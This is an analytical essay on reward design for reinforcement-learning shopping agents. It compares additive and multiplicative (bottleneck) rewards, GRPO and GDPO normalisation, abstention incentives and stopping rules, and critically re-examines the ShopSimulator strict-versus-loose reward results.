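Some requirements can't be met, or the software can't recognise when they are. For example, WebShop's software overlooks some synonyms, so an agent may lose a point however well it shops. If the software never recognises one of four attributes, the product of the scores can't exceed 0.75, but the agent can still learn from the other attributes. If it never recognises the only option on an order, the product is always 0 and the agent learns nothing from that order, while the average over requirements still distinguishes good purchases from bad ones. Occasional errors also do more harm with the product, because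 wrongly failing the only option gives a perfect purchase the same score as no purchase.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

The untrained Qwen3-8B model in the ShopSimulator experiments fully succeeded on 6.48% of the orders in which it had to question a simulated customer. If every order had that success rate and the eight rollouts in a group were independent, about 59% of groups ($0.9352^8$) would have no successes. The true share is probably higher, because orders vary in difficulty and all eight rollouts are more likely to fail on a hard order. Under an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns nothing from these groups.

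The product gives a model this weak only a little partial credit. The model's average strict reward was 8.12 points out of 100, with 6.48 from full successes and only 1.64 from partly right purchases, whereas its average loose reward was 34.98. If the partly right purchases scored 0.4 on average, they made up about 4% of the rollouts, and around 41% of the groups would still contain only zeros.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, measured a similar loss on another kind of task. They train customer-service agents to cope with software tools that fail. An agent that completes the task earns up to 1, less deductions for long or repetitive attempts. One that fails earns up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions it carried out. Without this partial credit, the reward would not vary on 38% of the training tasks, though that figure may include some tasks that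 the model always solves. In some training episodes, the environment blocks every route to a solution, so no attempt can earn the completion reward. Chen and colleagues decided not to reward giving up, because doing so might make the agent stop too early on tasks that it could solve.

Partial credit has its own risk, again because of the normalisation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a paper on agents whose training collapsed under an extra reward for predictions, proves that when every attempt in a group fails, the weight on a small extra reward cancels out. *ViRA* (2026) shows the same effect for small penalties. If one of eight otherwise equal rollouts receives an extra penalty, its advantage is $-\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$, however small the penalty is. The factor of 0.3 in the customer-service reward therefore keeps failures below most successes, but it doesn't weaken the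 comparison between failures. In a group without a success, the model learns to collect whatever partial credit is easiest, as strongly as it would without the factor.

In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead rank the rollouts when all rewards in a group are zero. They rank them by the share of steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that rollout. "Coverage" in the title refers to this share, not to the share of requirements met. They normalise these shares like rewards and multiply the result by 0.3. If any rollout in the group earns a reward, they use the ordinary advantages.

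In WebShop, this method raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO from 56.8% to 60.9%. With GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual steps taken from the same state, the rate rose from 65.0% to 72.4%. The gain with GRPO is about as large as the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.8 points without the method and 2.2 with it. Resampling each task until the rewards differed reached 62.9%, slightly better than the method with GRPO, but required many more rollouts. With GiGPO, using the exploration bonus all the time gave 68.8%, compared with 72.4% when it was used only in failed groups.

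The bonus helps agents find their first successes, but it doesn't show which requirement is weakest, or even which failed attempt came closest to succeeding. Yang and colleagues tested whether it could identify the closer attempt by resuming 246 pairs of failed rollouts in a simulated household for 25 more steps. The rollouts that had explored more then succeeded in 4.47% of cases and the others in 3.25%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

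### Normalising each reward separately

A trainer can normalise the scores before combining them, instead of looking for a better formula to combine them. Liu and colleagues' GDPO computes a GRPO-style advantage for each reward separately, adds these advantages up for each rollout, and normalises the sums across all the tasks in the training batch. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed normalising each reward on its own, mainly to stop rewards on larger scales from dominating. Tang, Gaoyang and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deep Research in LVLMs via Parallel Relative Policy Optimization*, also normalise each reward separately, for models that analyse charts, and give each reward its own training objective.

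Liu and colleagues use an example with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards to show what is lost by adding rewards before normalizing them. Each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. GRPO gives both rollouts an advantage of zero if their totals are equal, and gives −0.71 to the lower and +0.71 to the higher if they differ. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the one used above.) So when one rollout meets neither requirement, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both. Under GDPO, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41.

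Adding also hides which requirements a rollout met. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that GRPO can't distinguish sets of scores with the same weighted sum. Bottleneck rules have this problem too, since scores of 0.5 and 1 have the same product and the same minimum as scores of 1 and 0.5. GDPO still has it in some cases. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three rollouts each meet exactly one of two requirements, two meeting the first and one meeting the second. They state that GDPO produces non-zero advantages here, which is true of the separate advantages for each requirement. But each rollout's two advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

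For a weak requirement, GDPO's separate normalisation has an effect similar to the one Wang and colleagues attribute to the bottleneck reward. If one rollout in eight gets the colour right, its advantage for colour is +2.65, compared with +1 if half of them do. Success on a rarely met requirement therefore gets a larger advantage, whatever the other scores are. A rare failure likewise gets a larger negative advantage, so GDPO also puts extra pressure on requirements that the model almost always meets. If no rollout gets the colour right, the advantage for colour is zero, as in GRPO.

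Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. One was tool calling, where a model has to write correct commands in a fixed format. Over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO preserves the sizes of the rewards, but this is evidently not a simple fix, since the model then reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0%.

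The results in mathematics and programming are more mixed than the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" suggests. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the smallest model reached 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. But on several other sets GRPO tied or was slightly more accurate. In programming with three rewards, the share of tests passed was almost the same, although GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. *Two is better than one* (2026) offers some independent support for normalising each reward separately. With two rewards, this gave a peak accuracy of 73.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 69.4% for adding the rewards before normalising.

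GDPO did not stop models from learning the easier requirement first. In the mathematics experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the maximum length reward after about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. With a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points.

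The priority did change when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only if the answer was also correct. This gate makes the easier reward depend on the harder one, as a bottleneck rule does. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. This is more direct evidence for the bottleneck idea than the derivatives are, because the requirements stayed the same and only the dependence between their rewards changed. However, it comes from one model and two competing requirements, and results on the easier requirement got worse as those on the harder one improved.

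## Why a bottleneck reward may favour accuracy over completion

Wang and colleagues state that the additive reward favours completion over accuracy, but they do not derive this from the formulas. A derivation can start from a choice that shopping agents often face. When an agent has found a product that is nearly right, it can either buy it or use its remaining steps to look for a better one.

### Buy now or keep searching

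Suppose the agent has found the black-and-red badminton shoes. Buying them earns a reward $f$, which is 0.71 under the average over requirements and 0.375 under the product. If the agent keeps searching, it finds a perfect match with probability $s$ and earns 1. Otherwise it runs out of steps and earns 0. The expected reward of searching is therefore $s$, and the agent should buy the flawed pair if $f > s$.

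At $s = 0.5$, buying earns more under the average and searching earns more under the product. The two policies have very different results.

| | Buys the flawed pair | Keeps searching |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 100% | 50% |
| Share of purchases that are fully right | 0% | 100% |
| Full success | 0% | 50% |
| Coverage | 71% | 50% |
| Expected reward, average over requirements | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Expected reward, product | 0.375 | 0.50 |

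The two rewards favour different policies only when $s$ is between 0.375 and 0.71. Below that range the agent should buy under both rewards, and above it the agent should search. The range depends on the flaw. It narrows to between 0.75 and 0.86 if the shoes miss only one of the four attributes, and it runs from 0 to 0.75 for the sneaker in the wrong colour, where colour is the only option. Under the all-or-nothing reward, any chance of a perfect match is worth more than a flawed purchase.

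GRPO pushes the model in the same direction as this rule. If some rollouts in a group buy the flawed pair and a fraction $s$ of the others find a perfect match, the group's mean reward lies between $f$ and $s$, so the flawed purchases have a positive advantage exactly when $f > s$. For example, if four rollouts buy the flawed pair, two find a perfect match and two run out of steps, each flawed purchase has an advantage of +0.29 under the average reward and −0.17 under the product reward.

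To follow the rule order by order, an agent also needs a reasonable estimate of $s$. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies similar decisions, in which a language model can commit to an answer or first gather information at a penalty. In one task, the model can answer a factual question from memory or look it up. Looking it up multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of answering correctly after the lookup, times that factor, exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory.

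Ding and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did not learn the best policy, even in such simple settings. One reason is that the models misjudged their own chances. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.618, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.029. Qwen3-8B, the model that Wang and colleagues trained for shopping, could follow the best policy in a toy problem when the prompt included the probabilities. Without them, a shopping agent may learn one habit for all orders, such as buying the first decent match, and the reward then determines only which habit scores best on average.

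The agent must also know that the shoes are flawed, and a bottleneck reward can make it worthwhile to read the product page to find out. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the mistakes in Claude-4-Sonnet's failed rollouts, nearly 80% of the errors at the buying step were purchases made without confirming important details or after the customer had refused. Suppose an agent thinks a pair is equally likely to be perfect or to have the flaws of the black-and-red shoes. Buying it unchecked has an expected reward of 0.86 under the average and 0.69 under the product. If the agent checks first, it can keep searching when it finds the flaws. With $s = 0.5$, this raises the expected product to 0.75 but doesn't raise the expected average, because an agent rewarded by the average would buy the flawed pair anyway.

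### When the agent can go back

Completion falls only if the agent permanently gives up the flawed pair when it keeps searching. If it can return to that pair after a failed search, searching earns $s + (1-s)f$, which is at least $f$ under any of these rewards. At $s = 0.5$, it earns 0.86 under the average and 0.69 under the product. The agent should then search under both rewards, completing every order and getting half of them fully right.

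Economists call this "search with recall". Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a general version in which a searcher pays a fee to learn what each source offers. Laura Doval notes that the model allows recall, meaning the searcher can return to an earlier find. The solution gives each source a reservation price. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), which applies the model to repeated sampling from a language model, defines this price as the value at which the expected improvement equals the fee. The searcher stops once the best find so far is worth more than the reservation price of every remaining source.

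If searching reduces the reward, the average and the product can again favour different policies, but both policies now complete every order. If a search lowers the reward by 0.2 and finds a perfect match half the time, the reservation price $z$ satisfies $0.5(1-z) = 0.2$, so $z = 0.6$. The flawed pair is worth more than 0.6 under the average, so the agent should buy it. Under the product it is worth less, so the agent should search first and buy the flawed pair only if the search fails. The policy favoured by the product gets half the orders fully right.

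In a simulated shop, an agent can return to a product it saw earlier if it has enough steps left. Going back to the search page, repeating the query, reopening the product, choosing the colour and size, and buying takes about six actions. ShopSimulator allows 30 actions when the order contains all the details and 40 when the agent has to question the customer. Keeping six in reserve takes little away from the search, so a well-trained agent should rarely finish without buying something.

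The prompt for the agent that questions customers also tells it to buy the most suitable product before it reaches the limit, even if the customer is not satisfied. A model that obeys this instruction falls back on the flawed pair under either reward. The same prompt forbids buying a product that the customer has refused, so some purchases after a refusal may come from conflicting instructions rather than haste. In the experiments, completion was higher with the strict reward in two of the four scenarios and lower in the other two.

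### Step limits and penalties for not finishing

When the agent can't go back, the step limit affects the decision through $s$. Suppose each further attempt has a 20% chance of finding a perfect match. With $n$ attempts left, $s = 1 - 0.8^n$, which is 0.36 for two attempts, 0.49 for three, 0.67 for five and 0.74 for six. The agent should search if it has at least three attempts left under the product reward, or at least six under the average reward. With a generous limit, the agent should therefore search under both rewards, and its search is more likely to end in a purchase. This works in ShopSimulator because annotators checked that each order has one item that fully satisfies it. In a real shop there may be no such item, in which case extra steps don't help.

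A trainer can also subtract a penalty $c$ when a rollout ends without a purchase. Searching then earns $s - (1-s)c$ on average, so the agent should search only if

$$s > \frac{f + c}{1 + c}$$

| Penalty $c$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest $s$ at which searching pays, average | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Lowest $s$ at which searching pays, product | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

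With a penalty of about 1.19 for buying nothing, the product favours buying the flawed pair in exactly the same cases as the average does with no penalty. In a GRPO group where every rollout either succeeds fully or buys nothing, the penalty has no effect, by *Shop-R1*'s result for groups with two reward levels. It matters when the group also contains flawed purchases. Under the product, even a small penalty gives buying nothing a lower reward than a purchase that scores zero on one dimension.

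In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such a penalty on agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. They compared a reward for exact matches with an F1 reward, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Both give 0 for a missing or completely wrong answer. Training with F1 collapsed because the model increasingly gave no answer, even though partial credit should make answering more attractive. The accuracy of the answers it did give stayed fairly stable.

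Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model avoiding risk and effort. The reward does not support this explanation, since it doesn't penalise effort and an answer can never score lower than no answer. An instability in the training process is more likely. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a missing answer and 0.1 for not searching stopped the collapse. With these penalties, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly matching answers to 42.9% of questions on average, compared with 39.1% under plain F1 and 42.2% under the exact-match reward. The two penalties were applied together, so their separate effects are unknown.

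Some trainers discard unfinished rollouts instead of scoring them. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards rollouts that exceed the limit on turns or length or never give a final answer, because they made training unstable. In the shop, this would remove failed searches and leave only successful ones, which each earn 1. Under both rewards, a flawed purchase would then look worse than searching, however small $s$ is. An agent trained this way could learn to search until it runs out of steps.

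### Declining to buy

Both rewards give an agent 0 for buying nothing. If it has one step left and can only buy the flawed pair, doing so earns 0.71 under the average reward and 0.375 under the bottleneck reward. A bottleneck reward can make an agent less willing to stop searching, but it can't make buying nothing score higher than a wrong purchase. It only narrows the gap between them, while the all-or-nothing reward removes the gap by giving 0 for both.

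A reward that penalises wrong answers more than abstentions gives a model a reason to decline. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average, so abstaining is better when $p$ is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0$, this threshold is 0 and the model should always answer. The paper suggests $\lambda = 1$ for homework help, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and $\lambda = 100$ for medical diagnosis, which gives 0.99.

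*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a fixed positive reward for stopping without an answer. If a shopping task gave a reward of 0.4 for declining to buy, an agent with only the flawed pair left should decline under the product reward but still buy under the average. Under the average, it should decline only if the reward for declining exceeded 0.71. A bottleneck reward gives flawed purchases a lower score, so a smaller reward for declining is enough to discourage them.

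Rewarding abstentions more than wrong answers too early in training can stop a model from learning the task. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer made the model abstain too often early in training, and it did not recover. When a group of rollouts contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a higher reward and become more likely. Once every rollout abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. The same could happen to a shopping agent. On orders that required questioning the customer, fewer than one in ten of the untrained Qwen3-8B's purchases were fully right, so with a penalty of 1 for any flaw, the model would do best by never buying.

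Other methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the model's ability. In *TIAR* (2026), this reward is 1 if every attempted answer in the group is wrong and 0 if half are right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on search agents, estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly before this training begins. It gives a higher reward for abstaining when that chance is low, and adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

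### When a partly right result is worth having

The stopping rule also gives a way to choose between the rewards. A designer can ask the customer what chance of getting the perfect shoes, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as getting the black-and-red pair for certain, and use the answer as $f$. The average is right if the answer is 71%, and the product is right if it is 37.5%. Someone who mainly needs badminton shoes by Saturday may give an answer close to 71%, and someone buying them to match a team kit may give one well below 37.5%.

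The all-or-nothing reward fits a customer who would return any flawed pair, but only if returns are free. If the shop doesn't accept returns, the customer loses 528 yuan on a flawed pair and would have been better off buying nothing. An average or product of scores between 0 and 1 can't reflect this loss because it can't be negative. Training then needs a penalty for wrong purchases and an option for the agent to decline to buy.

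*RealWorldShop* (2026) adds up reward terms for completing the task, meeting the customer's constraints, relying on the shop's catalogue and using tools correctly, then subtracts a penalty for faults including unsafe handling of transactions and unsupported claims about products. The agent can therefore earn some reward for a useful but incomplete recommendation and still lose reward for a dangerous step.

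A partly complete report is usually more useful than a partly correct purchase. If a client asks seven separate questions about a market, a report that answers five of them is useful, and someone else can research the other two. An agent that delivers a complete report half the time and nothing otherwise would serve this client worse than one that always answers five. An average reward suits such a task, provided the report states which questions it leaves unanswered. But if the seven answers are steps in one calculation, a single error may spoil the result, and a bottleneck reward is more suitable.

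### Precision and recall in tool use

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, tested a related trade-off, between solving more of a task and making fewer unnecessary tool calls. Their agents work on tasks that consist of $n$ sub-tasks with known answers, typically about four. If an agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ tool calls, its recall is $r = \hat n/n$ and its precision is $p = \hat n/c$. (The formula adds a tiny constant to $c$ to avoid division by zero.) The reward is their harmonic mean, also called F1:

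$$\frac{2pr}{p+r} = \frac{2\hat n}{n + c}$$

For comparison, Tian and colleagues trained one model on recall alone and another on precision alone. They kept the starting model, the data, the rollout settings and the GRPO algorithm the same. A rollout ended when the agent stopped calling tools, reached a length limit or had taken 32 turns.

With recall alone, the number of turns rose quickly as the agent made more tool calls. The rollouts became so long that training grew unstable and collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later. F1 kept both the number of turns and the training stable. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, the F1-trained model with 14 billion parameters averaged 3.2 steps per sub-task, and the one with 32 billion averaged 3.1. Both had averaged 3.1 before reinforcement learning.

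The stopping rule explains the direction of these changes. Suppose an agent has solved three of four sub-tasks with three calls, and one more call would solve the last with probability $s$. If the reward is recall alone, the call is worthwhile at any $s$ above 0, because a wasted call doesn't lower recall. If the reward is precision alone, the call is never worthwhile, because precision is already 1 and cannot rise. The agent could have earned the highest possible reward by stopping after its first successful call. If the reward is F1, the call is worthwhile when $s$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

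The contrast between precision and recall differs from the one between bottleneck and average rewards. Recall is the share of sub-tasks solved, so it is a kind of average reward. Precision divides the number of solved sub-tasks by the number of calls, so it measures how efficiently the agent uses calls, not whether it met the weakest requirement. An agent that solves only one of the four sub-tasks, with a single call, has perfect precision, but a bottleneck reward over all four would be zero.

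The bottleneck reward in this experiment is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $p$ and recall $r$ (the power mean with $q = -1$), which is low whenever either is low. The corresponding average reward is $(p+r)/2$. After one successful call on a task with four sub-tasks, precision is 1 and recall is 0.25. A second call then raises the expected F1 if its chance of success is above 0.20, but raises the expected average only if that chance is above 0.67. The average could therefore make an agent stop much too early. Tian and colleagues did not train a model on this average, so their ablation shows the danger of rewarding precision or recall alone but does not compare a bottleneck with an average.

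## The ShopSimulator comparison of strict and loose rewards

Testing the two claims directly requires training the same model on each kind of reward while changing as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues did this in ShopSimulator, their simulated shop, with a loose (additive) reward and a strict (multiplicative) one. They published their results in January 2026. The peer-reviewed version from July has the same results table and adds two small checks with human shoppers.

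### The shop and its customers

ShopSimulator is a text-based copy of part of Taobao, the largest Chinese online marketplace, as it stood in June 2025. The full catalogue has about 1.3 million products in 12 domains, from clothing to second-hand goods. Because a catalogue that large slows the software down, the experiments used a curated subset of about 24,000 products. Each of the smallest categories in this subset holds around 120 popular and similar items, so an agent can easily find a badminton shoe but has to compare many to find the right one. Annotators wrote the orders and avoided copying product titles, for example by asking for something "lightweight" instead of naming a weight.

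The agent works in one of four scenarios. In the single-turn scenario, it receives the whole order at the start. In the multi-turn scenario, it has to question a customer simulated by a large Qwen3 model. The customer starts with a vague request, gives details only when asked, and refuses a purchase until the agent has them all.

Both scenarios also have a personalised version, in which the agent sees a customer profile with facts such as age, shoe size, favourite brands and recent searches. The order then leaves out what the profile already covers. A language model drafted the 4,726 profiles from existing orders, and annotators revised them. In 67% of the personalised tasks, the profile supplies less than 40% of the clues to what the customer wants, and the order supplies the rest.

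To check the simulated shopper, Wang and colleagues had human experts play the customer in 20 multi-turn cases for four models. Three models had the same success rate with human and simulated shoppers, and the fourth, DeepSeek-R1, scored 36.67% with humans and 33.33% with the simulation. Counting each of the 20 cases once would give only multiples of 5%, so each case must have counted more than once. The similar results are reassuring, but 20 cases are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

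### How the training ran

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, separately for each scenario, using GRPO for 200 steps. At each step the model attempted 32 orders eight times each, so each run used 6,400 orders and produced 51,200 rollouts. The 6,400 orders are less than a third of the 21,962 available for training without profiles, but nearly twice the 3,383 available with profiles, so the personalised runs must have repeated some orders.

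The loose reward is WebShop's formula, and the strict reward multiplies the type factor by the scores on attributes, options and price.

Some models first went through a cold start, in which they learned to imitate 6,000 successful rollouts by GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, before any reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B went through these rollouts four times. This gives five models per scenario: the untrained model, one trained only on the strict reward, one trained only on the loose reward, one given only the cold start, and one given the cold start and then trained on the strict reward.

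### Results without a cold start

The table below compares the two rewards when training began from the untrained model. Figures are percentages of the highest possible value, averaged over the test orders.

| Scenario | Reward in training | Full success | Completion | Attributes | Options | Price | Loose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | Loose | 28.07 | 91.59 | 60.50 | 36.35 | 82.80 | 59.34 |
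| | Strict | 30.19 | 94.10 | 63.96 | 38.39 | 85.50 | 62.52 |
| Multi-turn | Loose | 18.64 | 92.60 | 50.25 | 22.16 | 80.60 | 49.55 |
| | Strict | 22.32 | 97.46 | 54.61 | 25.67 | 86.29 | 53.89 |
| Personalised single-turn | Loose | 32.98 | 99.77 | 69.48 | 42.22 | 88.32 | 66.91 |
| | Strict | 38.37 | 97.29 | 71.87 | 47.07 | 87.06 | 69.07 |
| Personalised multi-turn | Loose | 28.44 | 99.85 | 67.00 | 36.11 | 82.73 | 63.20 |
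| | Strict | 28.29 | 99.78 | 67.62 | 36.30 | 83.99 | 64.01 |

Wang and colleagues write that training on the strict reward "consistently outperforms" training on the loose one in all four scenarios. This is true of the average loose and strict scores, but not of full success. There, the strict reward did better in three scenarios and 0.15 points worse in the fourth, a difference of about two orders out of 1,343.

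In every scenario, the model trained on the strict reward earned more of the *loose* reward than the model trained on the loose reward itself (last column), which is more surprising than the success rates. This could not have happened if training had run until each model did as well as it could on its own reward, because the loose-trained model could have scored higher by behaving like the strict-trained one. The loose-trained models evidently still had room to improve after 200 steps. The experiment therefore shows the effect of each reward up to that point, which may differ from the behaviour each would eventually produce.

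The result also contradicts part of Wang and colleagues' explanation, that loose-trained models favour coverage or completion. These models had lower coverage than the strict-trained models in all four scenarios (the loose score is coverage adjusted for product type) and a lower completion rate in the first two.

### Did the weakest dimension gain the most?

Options are the weakest dimension for all eight models. If the strict reward directs learning to the weakest dimension, switching from loose to strict should raise the option score most. In the table, the option score rises most only in the personalised single-turn scenario, where options gain 4.9 points and attributes 2.4. In the other three scenarios, options gain less than either attributes or price.

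These raw differences are slightly biased against the explanation. An order without a purchase apparently scores zero on every dimension, so completing more orders raises every score, especially those on which the model's purchases already do well. One more typical purchase adds about 0.9 to the price total but only about 0.4 to the option total. Dividing each score by the completion rate removes this effect and gives the average per purchase. Switching from the loose to the strict reward changes these averages by the following numbers of points.

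| Scenario | Attributes | Options | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | +1.9 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Multi-turn | +1.8 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Personalised single-turn | +4.2 | +6.1 | +1.0 |
| Personalised multi-turn | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.3 |

Options now gain the most in two of the four scenarios. The price column is not very informative, since 83% to 91% of purchases were already within budget, leaving little room to improve.

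Even the large gain on options in the personalised single-turn scenario has a simpler explanation. Replacing a flawed purchase with a perfect one raises every score to 1, so the lowest score gains the most, whichever reward was used in training. In this scenario, the loose-trained model's flawed purchases averaged 0.14 on options, 0.55 on attributes and 0.83 on price. Under the strict reward, the share of perfect purchases was 6.4 points higher. If nothing else had changed, this would have added 5.5 points on options, 2.9 on attributes and 1.1 on price, close to the observed gains of 6.1, 4.2 and 1.0. The gain left unexplained is larger for attributes (1.3 points) than for options (0.6).

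The strict reward made perfect purchases more common in this scenario, but we can't tell from the scores whether it did so by concentrating on options. Examining the flawed purchases separately, or recording which dimension improved first during training, would test this better.

### Accuracy and completion

The claim that a bottleneck reward favours accuracy over completion is about the share of purchases that are fully right. This share is the full success rate divided by the completion rate, and it is shown here with the completion rate in brackets.

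| Scenario | Loose | Strict | Cold start alone | Cold start, then strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 30.6% (91.6%) | 32.1% (94.1%) | 34.2% (94.9%) | 40.2% (96.8%) |
| Multi-turn | 20.1% (92.6%) | 22.9% (97.5%) | 47.1% (62.2%) | 36.2% (98.1%) |
| Personalised single-turn | 33.1% (99.8%) | 39.4% (97.3%) | 31.7% (97.7%) | 69.0% (83.1%) |
| Personalised multi-turn | 28.5% (99.9%) | 28.4% (99.8%) | 30.6% (99.6%) | 34.7% (99.0%) |

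Without a cold start, only the personalised single-turn scenario fits the claim. In that scenario, the strict reward raised accuracy by 6.4 points and lowered completion by 2.5 points. The model trained with the strict reward made no purchase for about 36 of the 1,343 orders, compared with about three for the model trained with the loose reward. In the first two scenarios, the strict reward improved both accuracy and completion, and in the fourth it changed each by less than a point.

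The two rewards created different incentives to stop searching. Among the eight models trained without a cold start, a flawed purchase scored between 0.42 and 0.52 on average by the loose formula but only 0.03 to 0.09 by the strict one. These values come from subtracting the full successes from the average scores. The strict reward was therefore close to all-or-nothing in practice, although Wang and colleagues wanted to reward partial progress. By the stopping rule, an agent trained with the strict reward should keep searching unless its chance of finding a perfect match is very small.

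The agents did not do this. Wang and colleagues count the steps that four of their multi-turn models took, including questions to the customer.

| Multi-turn model | Successful rollouts | Failed rollouts | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.7 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Cold start alone | 20.5 | 32.7 | 29.1 |
| Strict reward | 5.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Cold start, then strict reward | 6.6 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

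The limit was 40 steps, but after training on the strict reward, the average failed attempt used fewer than 10. Nearly all of these attempts ended in a flawed purchase, since the model bought something on 97% of the orders. Three-quarters of the attempts failed, so although Wang and colleagues describe the short attempts as concise, a better agent would probably have used some of the spare steps to ask more questions or compare more products.

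The strict reward doesn't penalize taking many steps, so its formula doesn't explain why the rollouts became so short. Long attempts may have failed more often early in training, for instance because lists of products filled the model's 32,000-token context, and GRPO would then have made long attempts less likely. The paper doesn't report step counts for the loose reward, so it's unclear whether those agents stopped even sooner.

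### The model with 57% full success

The personalised single-turn scenario with a cold start looks most like a trade of completion for accuracy. The cold start alone gave 30.98% full success and 97.74% completion. Subsequent training on the strict reward raised full success to 57.33% and lowered completion to 83.08%. Across the 1,343 test orders, full successes rose from roughly 416 to 770, and completions fell from roughly 1,313 to 1,116.

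| Outcome | Cold start alone | Cold start, then strict |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect purchase | 416 | 770 |
| Flawed purchase | 897 | 346 |
| No purchase | 30 | 227 |

The model became more selective, but that accounts for only a small part of the improvement. If its only change had been to drop 197 of its flawed purchases, the share of perfect purchases would have risen from 32% to 37%. The share rose to 69% because the model also made 354 more perfect purchases.

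This seems to be partly because the model made better use of the profiles. It ignored relevant personal information in 41.5% of rollouts after the cold start alone, and in 8.2% after further training on the strict reward. The share in which it read too much into the profile fell from 21.4% to 13.7%.

These results don't isolate the effect of the strict reward, because Wang and colleagues did not train a model with a cold start followed by the loose reward. That model might also have learned to use the profiles. Its completion rate might have stayed near 98%, as the claim implies, but the fall in completion could equally come from something particular to this run.

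The other scenarios give some reason for doubt, since the same combination of cold start and strict reward never lowered completion there by more than 0.6 points. In the multi-turn scenario, the model with the cold start alone had learned to imitate GPT-4.1's long conversations and bought something on only 62.17% of orders, but 47.1% of its purchases were fully correct. Further training on the strict reward raised completion to 98.11% and lowered the share of fully correct purchases to 36.2%. Full success still rose, from 29.27% to 35.50%, because the model finished more orders. A strict reward counts every perfect purchase, so a model that often fails to finish can earn more reward by finishing more often.

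The cold start also mattered much more than the choice of reward. Adding it before training on the strict reward raised full success by 6 to 19 points across the four scenarios, with an average of 11.7. Switching from the loose to the strict reward without a cold start raised full success by an average of 2.8 points.

### How much could be chance

Wang and colleagues report one result for each model, without confidence intervals or repeated training runs. One source of error, the choice of test orders, can be roughly estimated from the sizes of the test sets, which were 1,459 orders without profiles and 1,343 with them. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ orders, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The squared standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the sum of their squared standard errors.

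| Scenario | Strict minus loose, full success | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | +2.1 | 1.7 | −1.2 to +5.4 |
| Multi-turn | +3.7 | 1.5 | +0.8 to +6.6 |
| Personalised single-turn | +5.4 | 1.8 | +1.8 to +9.0 |
| Personalised multi-turn | −0.2 | 1.7 | −3.6 to +3.3 |

On this estimate, the second and third differences are larger than the choice of orders would usually produce, and the other two are not. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, because both models faced the same orders and tend to fail on the same hard ones. (The estimate is approximate for another reason too. A success rate of 28.07% doesn't correspond to a whole number of orders out of 1,459, so the evaluation may have repeated some orders or left some out.)

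Variation between training runs is a larger concern. Two runs with the same reward can end up with different success rates because the model happens to try different things in each and learns from them. In the WebShop experiments by Yang and colleagues, the success rates of a smaller model trained with GRPO had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. If runs in ShopSimulator vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points even when the reward has no effect, which is as large as the largest gap in the table. An 8-billion-parameter model may well vary less, but a few repeated runs per reward would still improve the comparison more than a larger test set would.

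The paper's learning curves don't settle the comparison between strict and loose rewards. They show how the success rate on 128 random test orders changes during training, and with so few orders, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

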